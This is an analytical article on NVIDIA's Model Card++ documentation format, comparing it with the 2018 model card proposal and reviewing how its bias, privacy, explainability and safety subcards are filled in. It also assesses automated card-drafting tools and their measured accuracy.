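# Model Card++: NVIDIA's extended documentation for AI models

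## From the original model card to Model Card++

Model Card++ is NVIDIA's format for documenting the AI models it publishes. It extends the model card, a short structured document that accompanies a trained model and sets out its uses, data, performance and limits. A Model Card++ starts with an Overview that, like an ordinary model card, covers the model's description, licence, architecture, data and performance. NVIDIA then adds a general statement about how it develops models, called the ++ Promise, and four subcards, which are tables of fixed questions and answers on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security.

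These cards appear on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models, and on NGC (NVIDIA GPU Cloud), NVIDIA's online catalog of AI software. NVIDIA and other vendors use NGC to distribute pretrained models, containers (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run), software development kits, and Helm charts, which automate software installation on a cluster of servers. According to NVIDIA's *NGC Catalog User Guide*, anyone can view and download items from the public catalog without signing in. Companies can also keep their own models in a private registry.

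On NGC, the page for NVIDIA's *PeopleNet*, a network that detects people in images, includes a statement that the ++ Promise backs the model. Its bias subcard is a table with two rows. On Hugging Face, the parts of a Model Card++ can appear on one long page, as in the card for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-8B*, a model that answers questions about video for use in robotics.

### The 2018 proposal

A team at Google and the University of Toronto introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). The paper started from the observation that people who wanted to use a trained model could not tell where it would fail. Its leading example was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. Her later work with other researchers showed that such systems, which were already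 in use, made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

As a remedy Mitchell and colleagues proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections:

- Model Details, such as the developer, version and licence
- Intended Use, including uses for which the model is unfit
- Factors, meaning the groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary
- Metrics
- Evaluation Data
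- Training Data
- Quantitative Analyses
- Ethical Considerations
- Caveats and Recommendations

The proposal centres on disaggregated evaluation, in which the developer reports performance separately for different groups of people or conditions as well as on average. Suppose a face detector finds every face in 90% of a test set but only half the faces in the remaining 10%. Its overall score is 95%, and a buyer who sees only that figure cannot know that the detector misses half the faces in one group.

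Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for each factor alone and for combinations of factors, which they call intersectional results. They explain the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused the company of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that General Motors hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white and hired as secretaries, while the Black people were men and hired for the factory, so separate tables of hiring by sex and by race would have shown no problem.

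Two example cards show the method at work. One documents a classifier that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling. The team tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and reported four error rates by age, by gender and by the two together, with 95% confidence intervals:

- the false positive rate, the share of unsmiling faces that the model takes for smiling ones
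- the false negative rate, the share of smiling faces that it misses
- the false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" verdicts that are wrong
- the false omission rate, the share of its "not smiling" verdicts that are wrong

The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, meaning that "smiling" predictions were wrong more often for them. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate. The card has no results by race or skin type, the comparison that had motivated the proposal, because no public set of smiling faces had those labels.

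The other example documents a classifier from Perspective API, a service that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The team tested it on artificial sentences, made by inserting different identity terms into the same templates. Version 1 of the classifier performed badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian". After its developers worked on that bias, version 5 performed far more evenly across the terms. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with every release.

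"Model Cards for Model Reporting" cautioned that a card's quality depends on the integrity of the person who writes it, and that standards strict enough to prevent misleading cards were unlikely in the near term. It therefore recommended third-party audits alongside the cards. It also let developers adapt the sections to the model, and accepted that a company with proprietary training data could disclose only basic information about it.

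### Why NVIDIA extended the format

Others besides NVIDIA have found the 2018 format too thin. *Building Trust* (2024) argues that industry has since begun to ask different questions about models, and that the format needs updating and a consistent minimum set of fields. NVIDIA explains its own reasons mainly in a developer blog post, *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++*, which relies heavily on a survey.

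NVIDIA reports that 90% of the developers in that survey agreed that model cards are important and 70% would recommend them as they were. When choosing a model, respondents most wanted information on performance and licensing, followed by ethical considerations. They also asked for more information about safety and security and about the data behind a model, particularly unwanted bias.

In its research, NVIDIA found problems with the accessibility and content quality of existing model cards. Developers had trouble finding the cards, so each one should be stored with its model in the same repository. A card also doesn't help readers who can't understand it, so NVIDIA recommends a consistent structure, a simple format, clear language and fields that people can search and filter.

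The survey is hard to assess because NVIDIA's post does not give the sample size, the wording of the questions or the date. NVIDIA also does not explain how it recruited respondents, saying only that they included developers who used its own models and others from across the industry. Agreeing that model cards are "important" does not commit a developer to anything. The 70% figure is more informative, but it is as much evidence against a redesign as for one, since most of these developers were willing to recommend the cards they had. The percentages also cover only developers, while NVIDIA wants its cards to serve students, policymakers and other non-technical readers as well.

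The ranking explains only some of what NVIDIA added. The top two items, performance and licensing, already belonged in an ordinary model card. The subcards on bias and on safety and security answer requests from respondents, but NVIDIA reports no requests for privacy or explainability. The four subcards correspond one for one to the principles listed on NVIDIA's policy page, *Trustworthy AI*, which are privacy, safety and security, transparency, and nondiscrimination. Company policy probably shaped the subcards at least as much as the survey did. NVIDIA now also revises its documentation to keep pace with laws such as the EU's AI Act.

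### How NVIDIA built it, and when

Before Model Card++, NGC had a simpler form of documentation. NVIDIA's *Deploy AI Models with Confidence with the New Model Credentials Feature* announced a "report card" for each pretrained model, with its accuracy, batch size, numerical precision, training dataset and throughput (how much data it processes in a given time). The report card also included the hardware configuration and a link to the recipe for rebuilding the model. These details helped engineers pick a model that would run well, but they didn't cover intended use, bias or privacy.

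NVIDIA started work on Model Card++ by comparing the model cards already on NGC with cards and templates from other organisations, including GitHub and Hugging Face. Staff from engineering, product, research, product security and legal teams took part. They ran a pilot with engineers to find out what further information the company could provide consistently. They found that NVIDIA could add its measures against unwanted bias to the existing cards' section on ethical considerations. It could also describe where datasets came from and how it stored them and checked their quality.

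NVIDIA also worked with an unnamed consultant on algorithmic bias to develop a process for assessing unwanted bias that complies with data privacy law. Privacy law constrains this work because a developer cannot calculate error rates by race or sex without some record of the race or sex of the people in the test data. Mitchell and colleagues had already warned that group analysis must be balanced against individual privacy.

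NVIDIA dates the development of Model Card++ to 2020. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Brooks, Huang and Mace, 2024) dates the blog post about it to 19 September 2022 and lists Michael Boone, Nikki Pope, Chaowei Xiao and Anima Anandkumar as the post's authors. The forum page where jwitsoe shared the post also lists a thread about the credentials dated 21 August 2022, so the credentials feature is at least four weeks older than the post.

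NVIDIA revised the post in October 2025. The current text uses a recent language model, Nemotron Nano 9B v2, as its example and promotes a tool for generating cards, so it doesn't reliably show what the company wrote in 2022. NVIDIA is the only source for the 2020 date. The date may well refer to internal work, since even the revised post introduces the format as new and describes in the future tense what each card will contain.

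### The ++ Promise

The promise opens with the words "We value you, the datasets, the diversity they represent" and continues with seven points about the model and its data. In NVIDIA's wording on the Cosmos-Reason2-8B card, which the following list paraphrases, the company has:

- verified compliance with current disclosure laws, regulations and industry standards
- verified compliance with privacy labelling requirements
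- noted whether NVIDIA or a third party collected the data
- described the technical limitations
- checked that the people whose data it holds have access to proper disclosure, in keeping with their requests
- reviewed the model and data before release
- tagged known restrictions and possible safety implications

This text is standard. NVIDIA's card for Cosmos-1.0-Diffusion, a family of video generators with a licence from January 2025, has the same seven points word for word, although those models do a quite different job. None of the points cites a particular law, names a reviewer or gives a result. Readers can hold NVIDIA to the promise as a statement of company practice, but it doesn't help them tell one model from another. On the PeopleNet page, NVIDIA describes the scope more narrowly, as the quality of the training datasets.

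### The two formats compared

| | Original model card (2018) | Model Card++ |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Nine sections on one to two pages | Overview, ++ Promise and four subcards |
| Results by group | A section of their own, for single factors and combinations | No section of their own; some bias subcards have a field for a metric |
| Training data | Same detail as for evaluation data, where possible | Collection and labelling methods in the Overview; a provenance question in the privacy subcard |
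| Privacy | An optional addition | A subcard |
| Explainability | An optional addition | A subcard |
| Safety | Questions on risks and human life, under Ethical Considerations | A subcard |
| General pledge | None | ++ Promise |

Brooks and colleagues count NVIDIA among the companies that adopted Google's common schema. Most of the Overview follows that schema. Model Card++ follows it much less closely on disaggregated evaluation, even though NVIDIA writes that its work on the format highlighted the importance of disclosing performance for different demographic groups.

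Published cards show that the format requires little measurement of bias. The bias subcard for Cosmos-Reason2-8B has one field on the participation of adversely affected groups in design and testing, and one on measures against unwanted bias. A developer can complete both without measuring anything. The card for the base version of the language model Nemotron 3 Nano, which a Hugging Face user has copied as NVIDIA's *STEM_Code / bias.md*, has a longer set of questions. The developer must also state which characteristic shows the greatest difference in performance and which has the worst performance overall. These questions come close to the 2018 proposal. But the field for the bias metric itself is marked "If Measured", and the answer in it is that the metric is not relevant for a base model.

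In NVIDIA's defence, the original sections were voluntary too, and results by skin type may matter little for a model that reasons about robot arms. But disaggregated evaluation also covers conditions such as lighting, which Mitchell and colleagues give as an example. NVIDIA warns on the Cosmos-Reason2-8B card that the model may struggle with low light and fast camera movement, but it gives no separate score for either and refers readers to a public leaderboard for the benchmark results. Under the 2018 format, a developer who had not run such tests would have had to leave the section on quantitative analyses visibly incomplete, whereas in a subcard they can fill the row with "None".

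## What the subcards ask and how published cards answer

NVIDIA answers many of the subcards' questions with a single word. A convenient example is its Hugging Face card for a content-safety classifier, which has all four subcards on one page.

### One card, four subcards

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a classifier that labels messages in a conversation between a person and a chatbot as "harmful" or "unharmful". Developers can use a standard list of 22 harm categories or write their own policy, such as a rule that a technical support bot must not give investment advice. NVIDIA built it by further training a small Google language model, Gemma-3-4B-it, on about 36,000 samples.

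The bias subcard has the same two fields as the one for Cosmos-Reason2-8B. NVIDIA answers "None" to the field on the participation of affected groups. In the field on measures against unwanted bias, it says it used automatic filters and human evaluation to check the reasoning texts in the training data for political bias and propaganda. These checks don't test whether the classifier treats messages about different groups of people the same way.

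The explainability subcard has eleven fields, including the intended users, how the model works, its technical limitations and its known risks. NVIDIA warns that the model may miss kinds of harm that were rare in its training data, such as specific types of harassment or hate speech. Another field is for the groups across which the developer has tested for comparable outcomes, and NVIDIA answers "Not Applicable". That answer is hard to accept, because identity hate is one of the model's categories and Mitchell and colleagues reported bias in a similar classifier.

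The subcard lists the performance metrics, but the scores are in the Overview. The main metric is F1, which combines the share of harmful messages the model catches with the share of flagged messages that are harmful. The average F1 is 0.848 on the standard categories without written-out reasoning and 0.842 with it. On custom policies, reasoning raises the score from 0.857 to 0.868. NVIDIA gives results for each public test set, which range from 0.73 to 1.00 on the standard categories with reasoning on, but doesn't break them down by the group a message is about.

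In the privacy subcard, NVIDIA answers "No" to whether it used personal data to create the model and "Yes" to whether it trained the model on data from user interactions. Both answers can be true if users' prompts contained nothing that identified anyone. But people do type names and health problems into chatbots, and the subcard has no field for explaining how NVIDIA handled such information. The Overview lists two existing datasets and the outputs of three open models as training data, but doesn't state which of these contain users' prompts. The other privacy fields cover dataset reviews, the origin of the data, privacy law, and requests for correction or removal.

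The safety subcard has four fields: the model's application, any life-critical impact, restrictions on use, and restrictions on the model and its data. NVIDIA answers "Not Applicable" on life-critical impact, although suicide and self-harm is one of the classifier's 22 categories and a service that relied on the classifier could overlook a person in danger. Under restrictions, NVIDIA cites the licence terms and the principle of least privilege, which limits staff to the access they need. The subcard has no field for the results of attacks on the model.

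### How the questions grew

NVIDIA has lengthened the form for its recent general-purpose language models. The bias subcard in *Nemotron 3 Nano* has eight rows: the two basic fields, three questions on measured bias that also appear on the base version's card, one row on methods for dealing with biases in internal data, and two identically labeled rows on tools for finding statistical imbalances.

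The metric NVIDIA names is accuracy on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a public test of whether a language model falls back on social stereotypes. An ambiguous question lacks the information needed to answer it. For example, a model might read about two colleagues, one aged 25 and one aged 70, and be asked which of them is forgetful. The right answer is that there is no way to tell from the text, and a model that picks the older colleague has relied on a stereotype.

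NVIDIA gives no BBQ score in the subcard. Under the greatest difference in performance, it writes that the model "shows high variance in the characteristics" at a high temperature, a setting that makes output more random, but it doesn't name a characteristic. NVIDIA uses the same sentence for the base version, for which it reports no bias metric, so the sentence looks like standard text. It answers "None" on measures against bias and lists "Age" as the worst-performing feature. It could hardly have picked out age without comparing results for several features, so it probably has figures it could have published.

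The larger model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16* does worst on "Physical Appearance". Here NVIDIA does describe a corrective step, further training with examples and human feedback, but its stated purpose is to handle data from "diverse age demographics", which doesn't address the weakness named one row earlier. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which NVIDIA (2026) released on 11 August, the company repeats the text about age word for word and leaves out the field for the worst-performing feature.

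The longest answers concern the training data. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA took 3,000 samples from each dataset and found that over 85% had no explicit mention of age, gender or ethnicity. In two large collections of web text and news, the samples that did contain such terms referred to men far more often than women, and "White" was the most frequent ethnic label. NVIDIA cautions that the tools it used were partly uncalibrated. For Lightning, it adds that only 0.9% of the samples from financial filings mention gender. These figures can help a developer who wants to train the model further, but they don't measure how often the finished model makes a stereotyped assumption.

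According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-30B-A3B-Reasoning* (2026), Nemotron 3 Nano Omni handles text, images, video and audio and was released in April 2026. Its bias subcard, copied on the Chinese code-hosting site GitCode, again names BBQ without a score. NVIDIA says it did not separately measure bias for each characteristic in this release. In the field for the worst-performing feature, it lists noisy recordings, distant microphones and possible quality problems with the English of some non-native speakers. The last is the only difference between groups of people that the subcard mentions, and NVIDIA gives no error rate for it.

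NVIDIA's documentation site does have a card with the scores, but Google supplied them. In Google's *Gemma Model Card*, the smaller of two Gemma models answers 62.58% of the ambiguous BBQ questions correctly and the larger one 92.54%. That 30-point gap would matter to a buyer choosing between them. Both figures are averages over all groups, so they still fall short of disaggregated evaluation.

NVIDIA has expanded the safety subcard too. Its *Safety & Security* subcard for a model built on Meta's Llama has the same four fields as the content-safety card, while the one for Omni has seven. One added field covers how the developer dealt with illegal or harmful content in the training data, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. NVIDIA mostly answers by describing content-safety tests, which require an overall score of at least 95% and no items in the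 category for sexual content involving minors. It doesn't give the results. In another row, NVIDIA states that it scanned the training datasets for child sexual abuse material. In the main card, NVIDIA adds that it used two independent safety models to flag and remove harmful samples.

The new privacy fields for Nemotron 3 Nano require NVIDIA to state whether people consented to the use of their data and how the company reduced the amount of personal data. Some rows now contain statements instead of questions. One has a paragraph about NVIDIA's copyright reviews and opt-out processes, which NVIDIA answers with "True". A developer who only has to confirm a ready-made statement is unlikely to add anything specific to the model.

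### The legal background

NVIDIA's post on its MCG toolkit, which drafts a Model Card++ from a model's code and documents, cites the EU AI Act and California's AB 2013 as legal reasons for fuller documentation. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. The bias subcard in *Upload 4 files*, a change that adds the four subcards to a model as separate files, also refers to a California source. Its words "protected classes" link to the California Senate's list of them.

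It is plausible to infer that the EU influenced particular fields, because the Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models and the longer forms appear on NVIDIA's recent general-purpose models. The classifier in *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* still has the two-field bias subcard, and the video game agent in *NitroGen* has the four-field safety subcard.

Developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025, though they have until August 2027 for models already on the EU market, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025). NVIDIA publishes such summaries, and in the one for Nemotron Nano v2 12B VL it names its German subsidiary as its authorised representative. The main card for Omni refers readers to another summary and describes how NVIDIA respected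 European opt-outs from text and data mining.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, providers document more detail than in the summary. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a standard form. Under the final *Model Documentation Form*, providers give some information to companies that build on the model and the rest to regulators on request. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* exempts many openly licensed models from these measures. If the exemption covers the Nemotron models, NVIDIA is publishing details about them that the code would not require it to share even privately.

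### Fourteen cards compared

The table below covers fourteen cards for speech, vision, language, medical and third-party models. The cards were chosen for variety rather than at random, so they can show how much the answers differ but not how common any answer is. The second column lists the subcards compared, though some models have others.

| Model and task | Subcards compared | Participation of affected groups | Measures against unwanted bias |
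|---|---|---|---|
| Riva Punctuation (Russian text) | Bias | None | None |
| Riva Conformer-XL (English speech) | Bias | Age, gender, linguistic background | Validation on a custom dataset |
| C-RADIOv2 (vision) | Bias | None | None |
| LPDNet (licence plates) | None; main card refers to all four | Not in main card | Not in main card |
| VITA (vision and language) | Bias, privacy | "None of the Above" | No measures taken |
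| Nemotron-4-340B-Base (language) | Bias | None | None |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (language) | Bias, privacy, safety | None | None; names BBQ |
| Nemotron 3 Super (language) | Bias | None | Further training, aimed at age; names BBQ |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (language) | Bias | None | Same text as Super; names BBQ |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (text, image, video, audio) | Bias, safety | None | Data filters and safety tests; names BBQ |
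| Nemotron 3 Content Safety (classifier) | Bias | None | None |
| Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B (classifier) | All four | None | Checks for political bias |
| Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator (medical video) | Bias, privacy | None | None |
| Gemma (third-party language model) | None; unfilled placeholder for the link | Not in card | Google's own text, with BBQ scores |

Of the twelve bias subcards in the table, only the one in NVIDIA's *RIVA Conformer-XL ASR English* gives an answer on participation other than "None" or "None of the Above". That answer lists three characteristics but doesn't explain how anyone took part. NVIDIA does report that it validated the speech recogniser across gender, age and linguistic background on a custom dataset. Mitchell and colleagues called for this kind of test, but the subcard gives no error rates, so a buyer can't tell whether NVIDIA found any differences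 between groups.

For some models, "None" is a reasonable answer. NVIDIA's *RIVA Punctuation* describes a model that adds punctuation to Russian text, and punctuation errors rarely harm anyone. NVIDIA's *TAO Commercial Pretrained C-RADIOv2 Model* describes one that turns images into numerical features for other models to use, so many of the risks depend on what developers build with it. The same argument is weaker for the large language model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Base*. Developers build on that model too, but stereotypes in its training text can carry over into everything they make from it.

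NVIDIA's *VITA* states that the company took no measures against unwanted bias. This admission is more useful than a vague assurance, because a buyer then knows to run their own tests. A bare "None" is less clear, because it can mean either that NVIDIA saw no need for measures or that it never looked into bias. A one-line reason would make clear which one applies.

The medical model, which generates surgical video for simulating and evaluating surgical robots, shows why the reason matters. Both answers in its *Bias Subcard* are "None", while in its *Privacy Subcard* NVIDIA states that it used personal data, did not collect the data itself, and limited the data to what was required. A hospital would want to know whose data this was and which patients or procedures were missing from it, but neither subcard has that information.

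Answers can also seem to contradict each other or link to the wrong document. In VITA's privacy subcard, NVIDIA reports that it has no mechanism for honouring requests to see or delete personal data, but also that its data complies with requests for correction or removal. Both might be true if, as NVIDIA states, there was no personal data. The privacy policy field links to a software licence agreement.

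Some developers write a specific answer where a stock phrase would have been accepted. In the *Safety & Security* subcard for a model that generates and reasons about physical scenes, NVIDIA warns that the model is not a safety-certified component and must not be the sole basis for life-critical decisions, which is a warning a robotics engineer can act on. Part of the same answer disclaims legal liability, so it is probably long partly for legal reasons.

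### Where readers find the subcards

On NGC, the subcards are in separate tabs. On Hugging Face, NVIDIA puts them in separate files for some models, such as the surgical simulator, and in the main card for others. Someone who reads only the main card can therefore miss the subcards, or see a reference to them but not find them.

The main card for Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B told readers to see the subcards, but in plain text without a link, before trebedea's change *Add subcards* put the ++ Promise and the four subcards into the card itself. The Gemma card's closing text also refers readers to the subcards, but where the link should be, it still has the placeholder "Insert Link to Model Card++ here".

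The main card in NVIDIA's *License Plate Detection (LPDNet) Model Card* gives more evidence about performance than many subcards do. It reports accuracy separately for American and Chinese plates, with 99.61% and 99.98% respectively for the newer versions meant for deployment. The Chinese test images vary in angle, illumination and sharpness, but the card gives no separate results for these conditions. A reader who looked only in the subcards for evidence of uneven performance would miss the comparison by country.

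### The risk data that NVIDIA says it stores

NVIDIA's risk framework suggests that the cards should contain more than they do. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, write that NVIDIA stores "all relevant data from the risk evaluation process" in its model cards. The process starts by placing each model in a category from MR1 to MR5, according to its intended use, its capabilities and how autonomously it acts. In a detailed assessment, staff then score each hazard from 1 to 64 with the formula

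risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Hazards that are hard to detect or predict score higher. Staff then estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. Neither the public card for Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B nor Omni's safety subcard includes a risk category, hazard scores or an estimate of remaining risk.

NVIDIA may keep fuller copies of the cards internally. But Simkin and colleagues also write that the documented results help customers integrate the models safely, which internal copies could not do, and their footnote cites the public blog post about Model Card++. The word "relevant" could also mean that NVIDIA publishes conclusions, such as known limitations, but not the scores.

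The framework also requires less documentation for low-risk models. For MR1 and MR2, engineers only have to document evaluation results, which could explain some of the thinner cards. That can't explain the surgical simulator's thin card if NVIDIA applied the framework to that model. Healthcare and robotics both count as MR3, where engineers must also document their measures to reduce risk, but the simulator's public bias subcard lists none.

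## NVIDIA's figures on coverage and automated drafting

The only figures on how many of NVIDIA's models have a Model Card++ are the company's own, in its *Sustainability Reports* for fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The fourteen cards can't show this.

| Fiscal year | Year ended | NVIDIA's count |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 January 2024 | More than 100 model cards improved to meet the Model Card++ standard |
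| 2025 | 26 January 2025 | More than 500 models that meet the standard |
| 2026 | 25 January 2026 | More than 1,000 models that meet the standard |

The count grew roughly tenfold in two years, although the first figure isn't quite comparable with the others. For fiscal 2024, NVIDIA counted the cards it improved during the year, while the later figures cover all models that met the standard.

In its blog post on the format, NVIDIA describes the subcards and the commitment behind them, then writes that "this applies to every model, across domains and use cases." This could be a rule for new releases rather than a claim that every existing model already has a card. Readers can't check the coverage without the total number of NVIDIA's models, which none of the three reports gives.

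NVIDIA says it published nearly one new model or dataset a day on Hugging Face in fiscal 2026. That is fewer than 365 models and datasets combined. If the number of compliant models rose by about 500 that year, some of the increase probably came from models published elsewhere or from older models with upgraded cards. NVIDIA could probably supply the total, because its staff register models in an internal inventory.

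The reports also don't explain what a card needs to meet the standard, including whether every field must have an answer or whether "None" is enough. A model with "None" in both rows of its bias subcard may therefore count the same as one with measured error rates.

NVIDIA pays the accounting firm PwC to review some of its sustainability figures, but not this one. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* for fiscal 2026 covers only greenhouse gas emissions and the share of clean electricity. The fiscal 2024 and 2025 reports cover only emissions and renewable electricity.

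### Release controls and the open template

NVIDIA has internal controls that could make its cards more complete. By fiscal 2024, it had a dashboard that measured how many of the essential pre-publication steps were complete for a model, with a current score and a target. It also required approval for models and datasets before commercial release. By fiscal 2025, it had extended this requirement to noncommercial releases, which can include research models that never become products.

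By then, NVIDIA had also added tools from QuantPi and other outside companies for independent tests of high-risk models. It had worked with a law firm to automate the search for legal obligations that apply when staff register a model.

NVIDIA doesn't publish the dashboard scores, the target or the number of models that failed to get approval. It also doesn't list the essential steps, so it is unclear whether a finished Model Card++ is one of them.

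NVIDIA demonstrated the Model Card++ format to US federal employees and the Society of Automotive Engineers in fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2025 it released the template as open source for other companies to use and adapt, and it began to automate its own work on the cards. It has since added open templates for datasets, containers, AI systems and blueprints, which are its reference designs for AI applications. Its yearly counts cover only its own models, so they don't show whether anyone else uses the templates.

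### How the toolkit drafts a card

NVIDIA had announced the MCG (model card generator) toolkit by 30 May 2026, when *Detecting Documentation Gaps Before AI Model Release?* (Morishige, 2026) described how it works. The toolkit was then in early access, and Morishige, who works at the IT company Classmethod, could not yet run it locally.

The user enters a link to a code repository or web page, or uploads a file. As NVIDIA describes it, the toolkit then works in these steps:

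1. Ingestion: the toolkit fetches the material, cuts it into short passages and sorts them into documentation, configuration files and code.
2. Retrieval: it searches for passages that are relevant to the card's fields. One model converts text into lists of numbers so that software can match passages by meaning, and another puts the best matches first. Documentation, configuration files and code each have a separate search.
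3. Extraction: GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, reads these passages and writes the answers. It follows the template and NVIDIA's guides on what belongs in each field.
4. Validation: the toolkit checks the answers before accepting them as structured data.
5. Subcards: once the Overview is complete, a separate stage drafts the four subcards from the same material.
6. Rendering: the toolkit turns the data into a readable page, which a person can edit before publishing it.

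NVIDIA doesn't explain what the validation step checks. If it checks only the format, a wrong but correctly formatted number would pass.

Companies can replace the language model, the template or the guides without rebuilding the rest. If a new law requires another disclosure, they can add it to the template.

Oracle is one of the first partners to use the toolkit in production, as part of its cloud service for AI. It uses a different language model for extraction, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, and has also tested GPT-OSS-120B. NVIDIA gives no results for Oracle's version, so this example doesn't show how good the resulting cards are.

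### NVIDIA's test results

NVIDIA tested the toolkit on public model repositories, measuring completion rate and accuracy. The completion rate is the share of all fields that have meaningful content. Accuracy is the share of answered fields that are correct, where placeholders such as "not found" don't count as answers.

NVIDIA judged the answers against the source documentation, so accuracy here means agreement with those documents. If a developer's description of a model contains a mistake and the toolkit copies it, the answer still counts as correct.

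NVIDIA reports overall completion of 91% and accuracy of 76%. Accuracy covers only the filled fields, so about 69% of all fields (0.91 × 0.76) were filled correctly, about 22% were filled incorrectly and 9% were left empty.

The company also gives results by model, but only for the Overview. The last column below multiplies completion by accuracy in the same way.

| Model | Time | Completion | Accuracy | Filled and correct |
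|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 56 s | 97% | 92% | 89% |
| Cosmos Reason 2 | 86 s | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Parakeet | 65 s | 92% | 87% | 80% |
| Proteina | 52 s | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Evo2, Gemma and Llama (average) | about 80 s | about 89% | about 80% | about 71% |

The overall accuracy of 76% is lower than the accuracy in every row, so it cannot be an average of these rows alone. NVIDIA may have included other models or the subcards in the overall figure. If the subcards lowered it, the toolkit is least reliable on the parts that distinguish Model Card++ from an ordinary card.

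The 76% may also already be the share of all fields that were filled and correct, since the last column averages 76% when the eight models are weighted equally. NVIDIA states that it scored only completed fields, so the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the multiplication above counts the empty fields twice, and the true share is 76% rather than 69%.

NVIDIA also ran the toolkit on five models after deleting all PDF, Markdown and plain text files from their repositories, which left little besides code and configuration files. Average completion fell to 61% and accuracy to 28%.

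These two figures can't be multiplied, because this time NVIDIA measured accuracy "only over verifiable fields". It doesn't define the term or say how many fields qualify. In a card with 100 fields, 28% would mean 28 correct answers if all the fields were verifiable, but only 14 if half of them were. The change of measure also means that the fall from 76% to 28% is not purely an effect of the missing documents.

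NVIDIA says the toolkit does not guess and that it marks a field as "not found" or "information not available" when it can't fill the field with confidence. The results don't fully support this. With the documentation in place, about a quarter of the answers the toolkit wrote were wrong. Some of these may be misreadings rather than guesses, but either way the user sees an answer with no warning.

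Morishige sees the toolkit as a way to find gaps in documentation and suggests blocking a release when too many fields are empty. That rule would catch the 9 empty fields in the example above but not the 22 wrong ones, so a reviewer also has to check the filled fields.

NVIDIA also overstates the toolkit's speed. It says the toolkit generates a full card, including the subcards, in under a minute for most repositories, but only two of the five rows in its table show times below 60 seconds. If those times cover just the Overview, as the table's caption suggests, a full card takes longer. The difference hardly matters for most developers, since even two minutes would be far quicker than writing a card by hand.

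### Independent tests of automated drafting

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested a similar approach with their own tool, MCGenie. They removed the cards from 48 popular Hugging Face models that had long, detailed ones, then gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining repository files and any papers about the models. Gemini had to fill in a template close to the 2018 format and cite a source for every piece of information. It was supposed to write "Insufficient information" where the files had no answer.

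Of the 48 generated cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct. The other 22 averaged 1.4 incorrect sections out of 34. About 2% of sections across all the cards were therefore incorrect, compared with about 24% of the filled fields in NVIDIA's test.

The comparison favors MCGenie because the 2% includes empty sections in the total, whereas NVIDIA's accuracy figure excludes placeholders. Toma and colleagues also used language models as judges and did not check the verdicts by hand. One of the two main judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the cards. Because the researchers selected models with detailed cards, their sample probably had better documentation than most.

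About 60% of the errors were mismatches between a statement and its cited source. For example, the generated card for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 lists 80 frequency channels for audio processing. That number appears in the paper, but the configuration file specifies 128. Another 23% or so were claims that the sources didn't support, even though the instructions allowed the model to write "not found" and leave a section empty.

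Toma and colleagues removed one type of file at a time and regenerated the cards to find out which inputs mattered most. Removing the papers made the biggest difference, while removing configuration files had little effect. NVIDIA's test without documentation is consistent with this result. A developer who has published a detailed paper can expect a much better draft than one who has published only code.

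In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built reference cards for 2,541 models and datasets from papers, code repositories and Hugging Face pages. They then had language models write cards from the papers alone and found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. Developers who adjust a tool until it fills nearly every field may therefore get more unsupported answers, so completion rate alone is not enough to judge a tool.

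### What automated drafting can repair

Of the problems NVIDIA found in its research on existing cards, inconsistent formatting is the easiest to fix. Toma and colleagues built a second tool, MCTidy, which moves the text of an existing card into a standard template. In the median card, it kept about 94% of the pieces of information, and only 1.9% of sections contained misplaced text.

But MCTidy also added or misinterpreted information in about 10% of sections. This happened most often in the sections on intended users and ethical considerations, each affected in 15 of the 48 cards. In the DeepSeek-V2-Chat card, it added broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original. NVIDIA's subcards cover similar subjects, and NVIDIA publishes no separate accuracy figure for them, so for now a human reviewer should check the subcards most carefully when reviewing a draft.

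Automated drafting also helps fill in missing fields when the information exists elsewhere, such as a licence in the repository or a list of datasets in a paper. The developer may never have copied it into the card.

Automated drafting can't replace an evaluation that nobody ran. In the model cards that Toma and colleagues studied, the section for results by combinations of groups was empty in 44 of the 48 originals and still empty in 41 of the generated versions. When Zhang and colleagues compared drafts by three language models, the drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, mainly because the sources had so little evidence on the subject.

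The same limit applies to the bias subcards for NVIDIA's recent language models, which name the BBQ test but give no score. The toolkit could add the scores if NVIDIA has them in a file, but if NVIDIA never ran the test, its engineers would have to run it first.

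## What outside research and comment show

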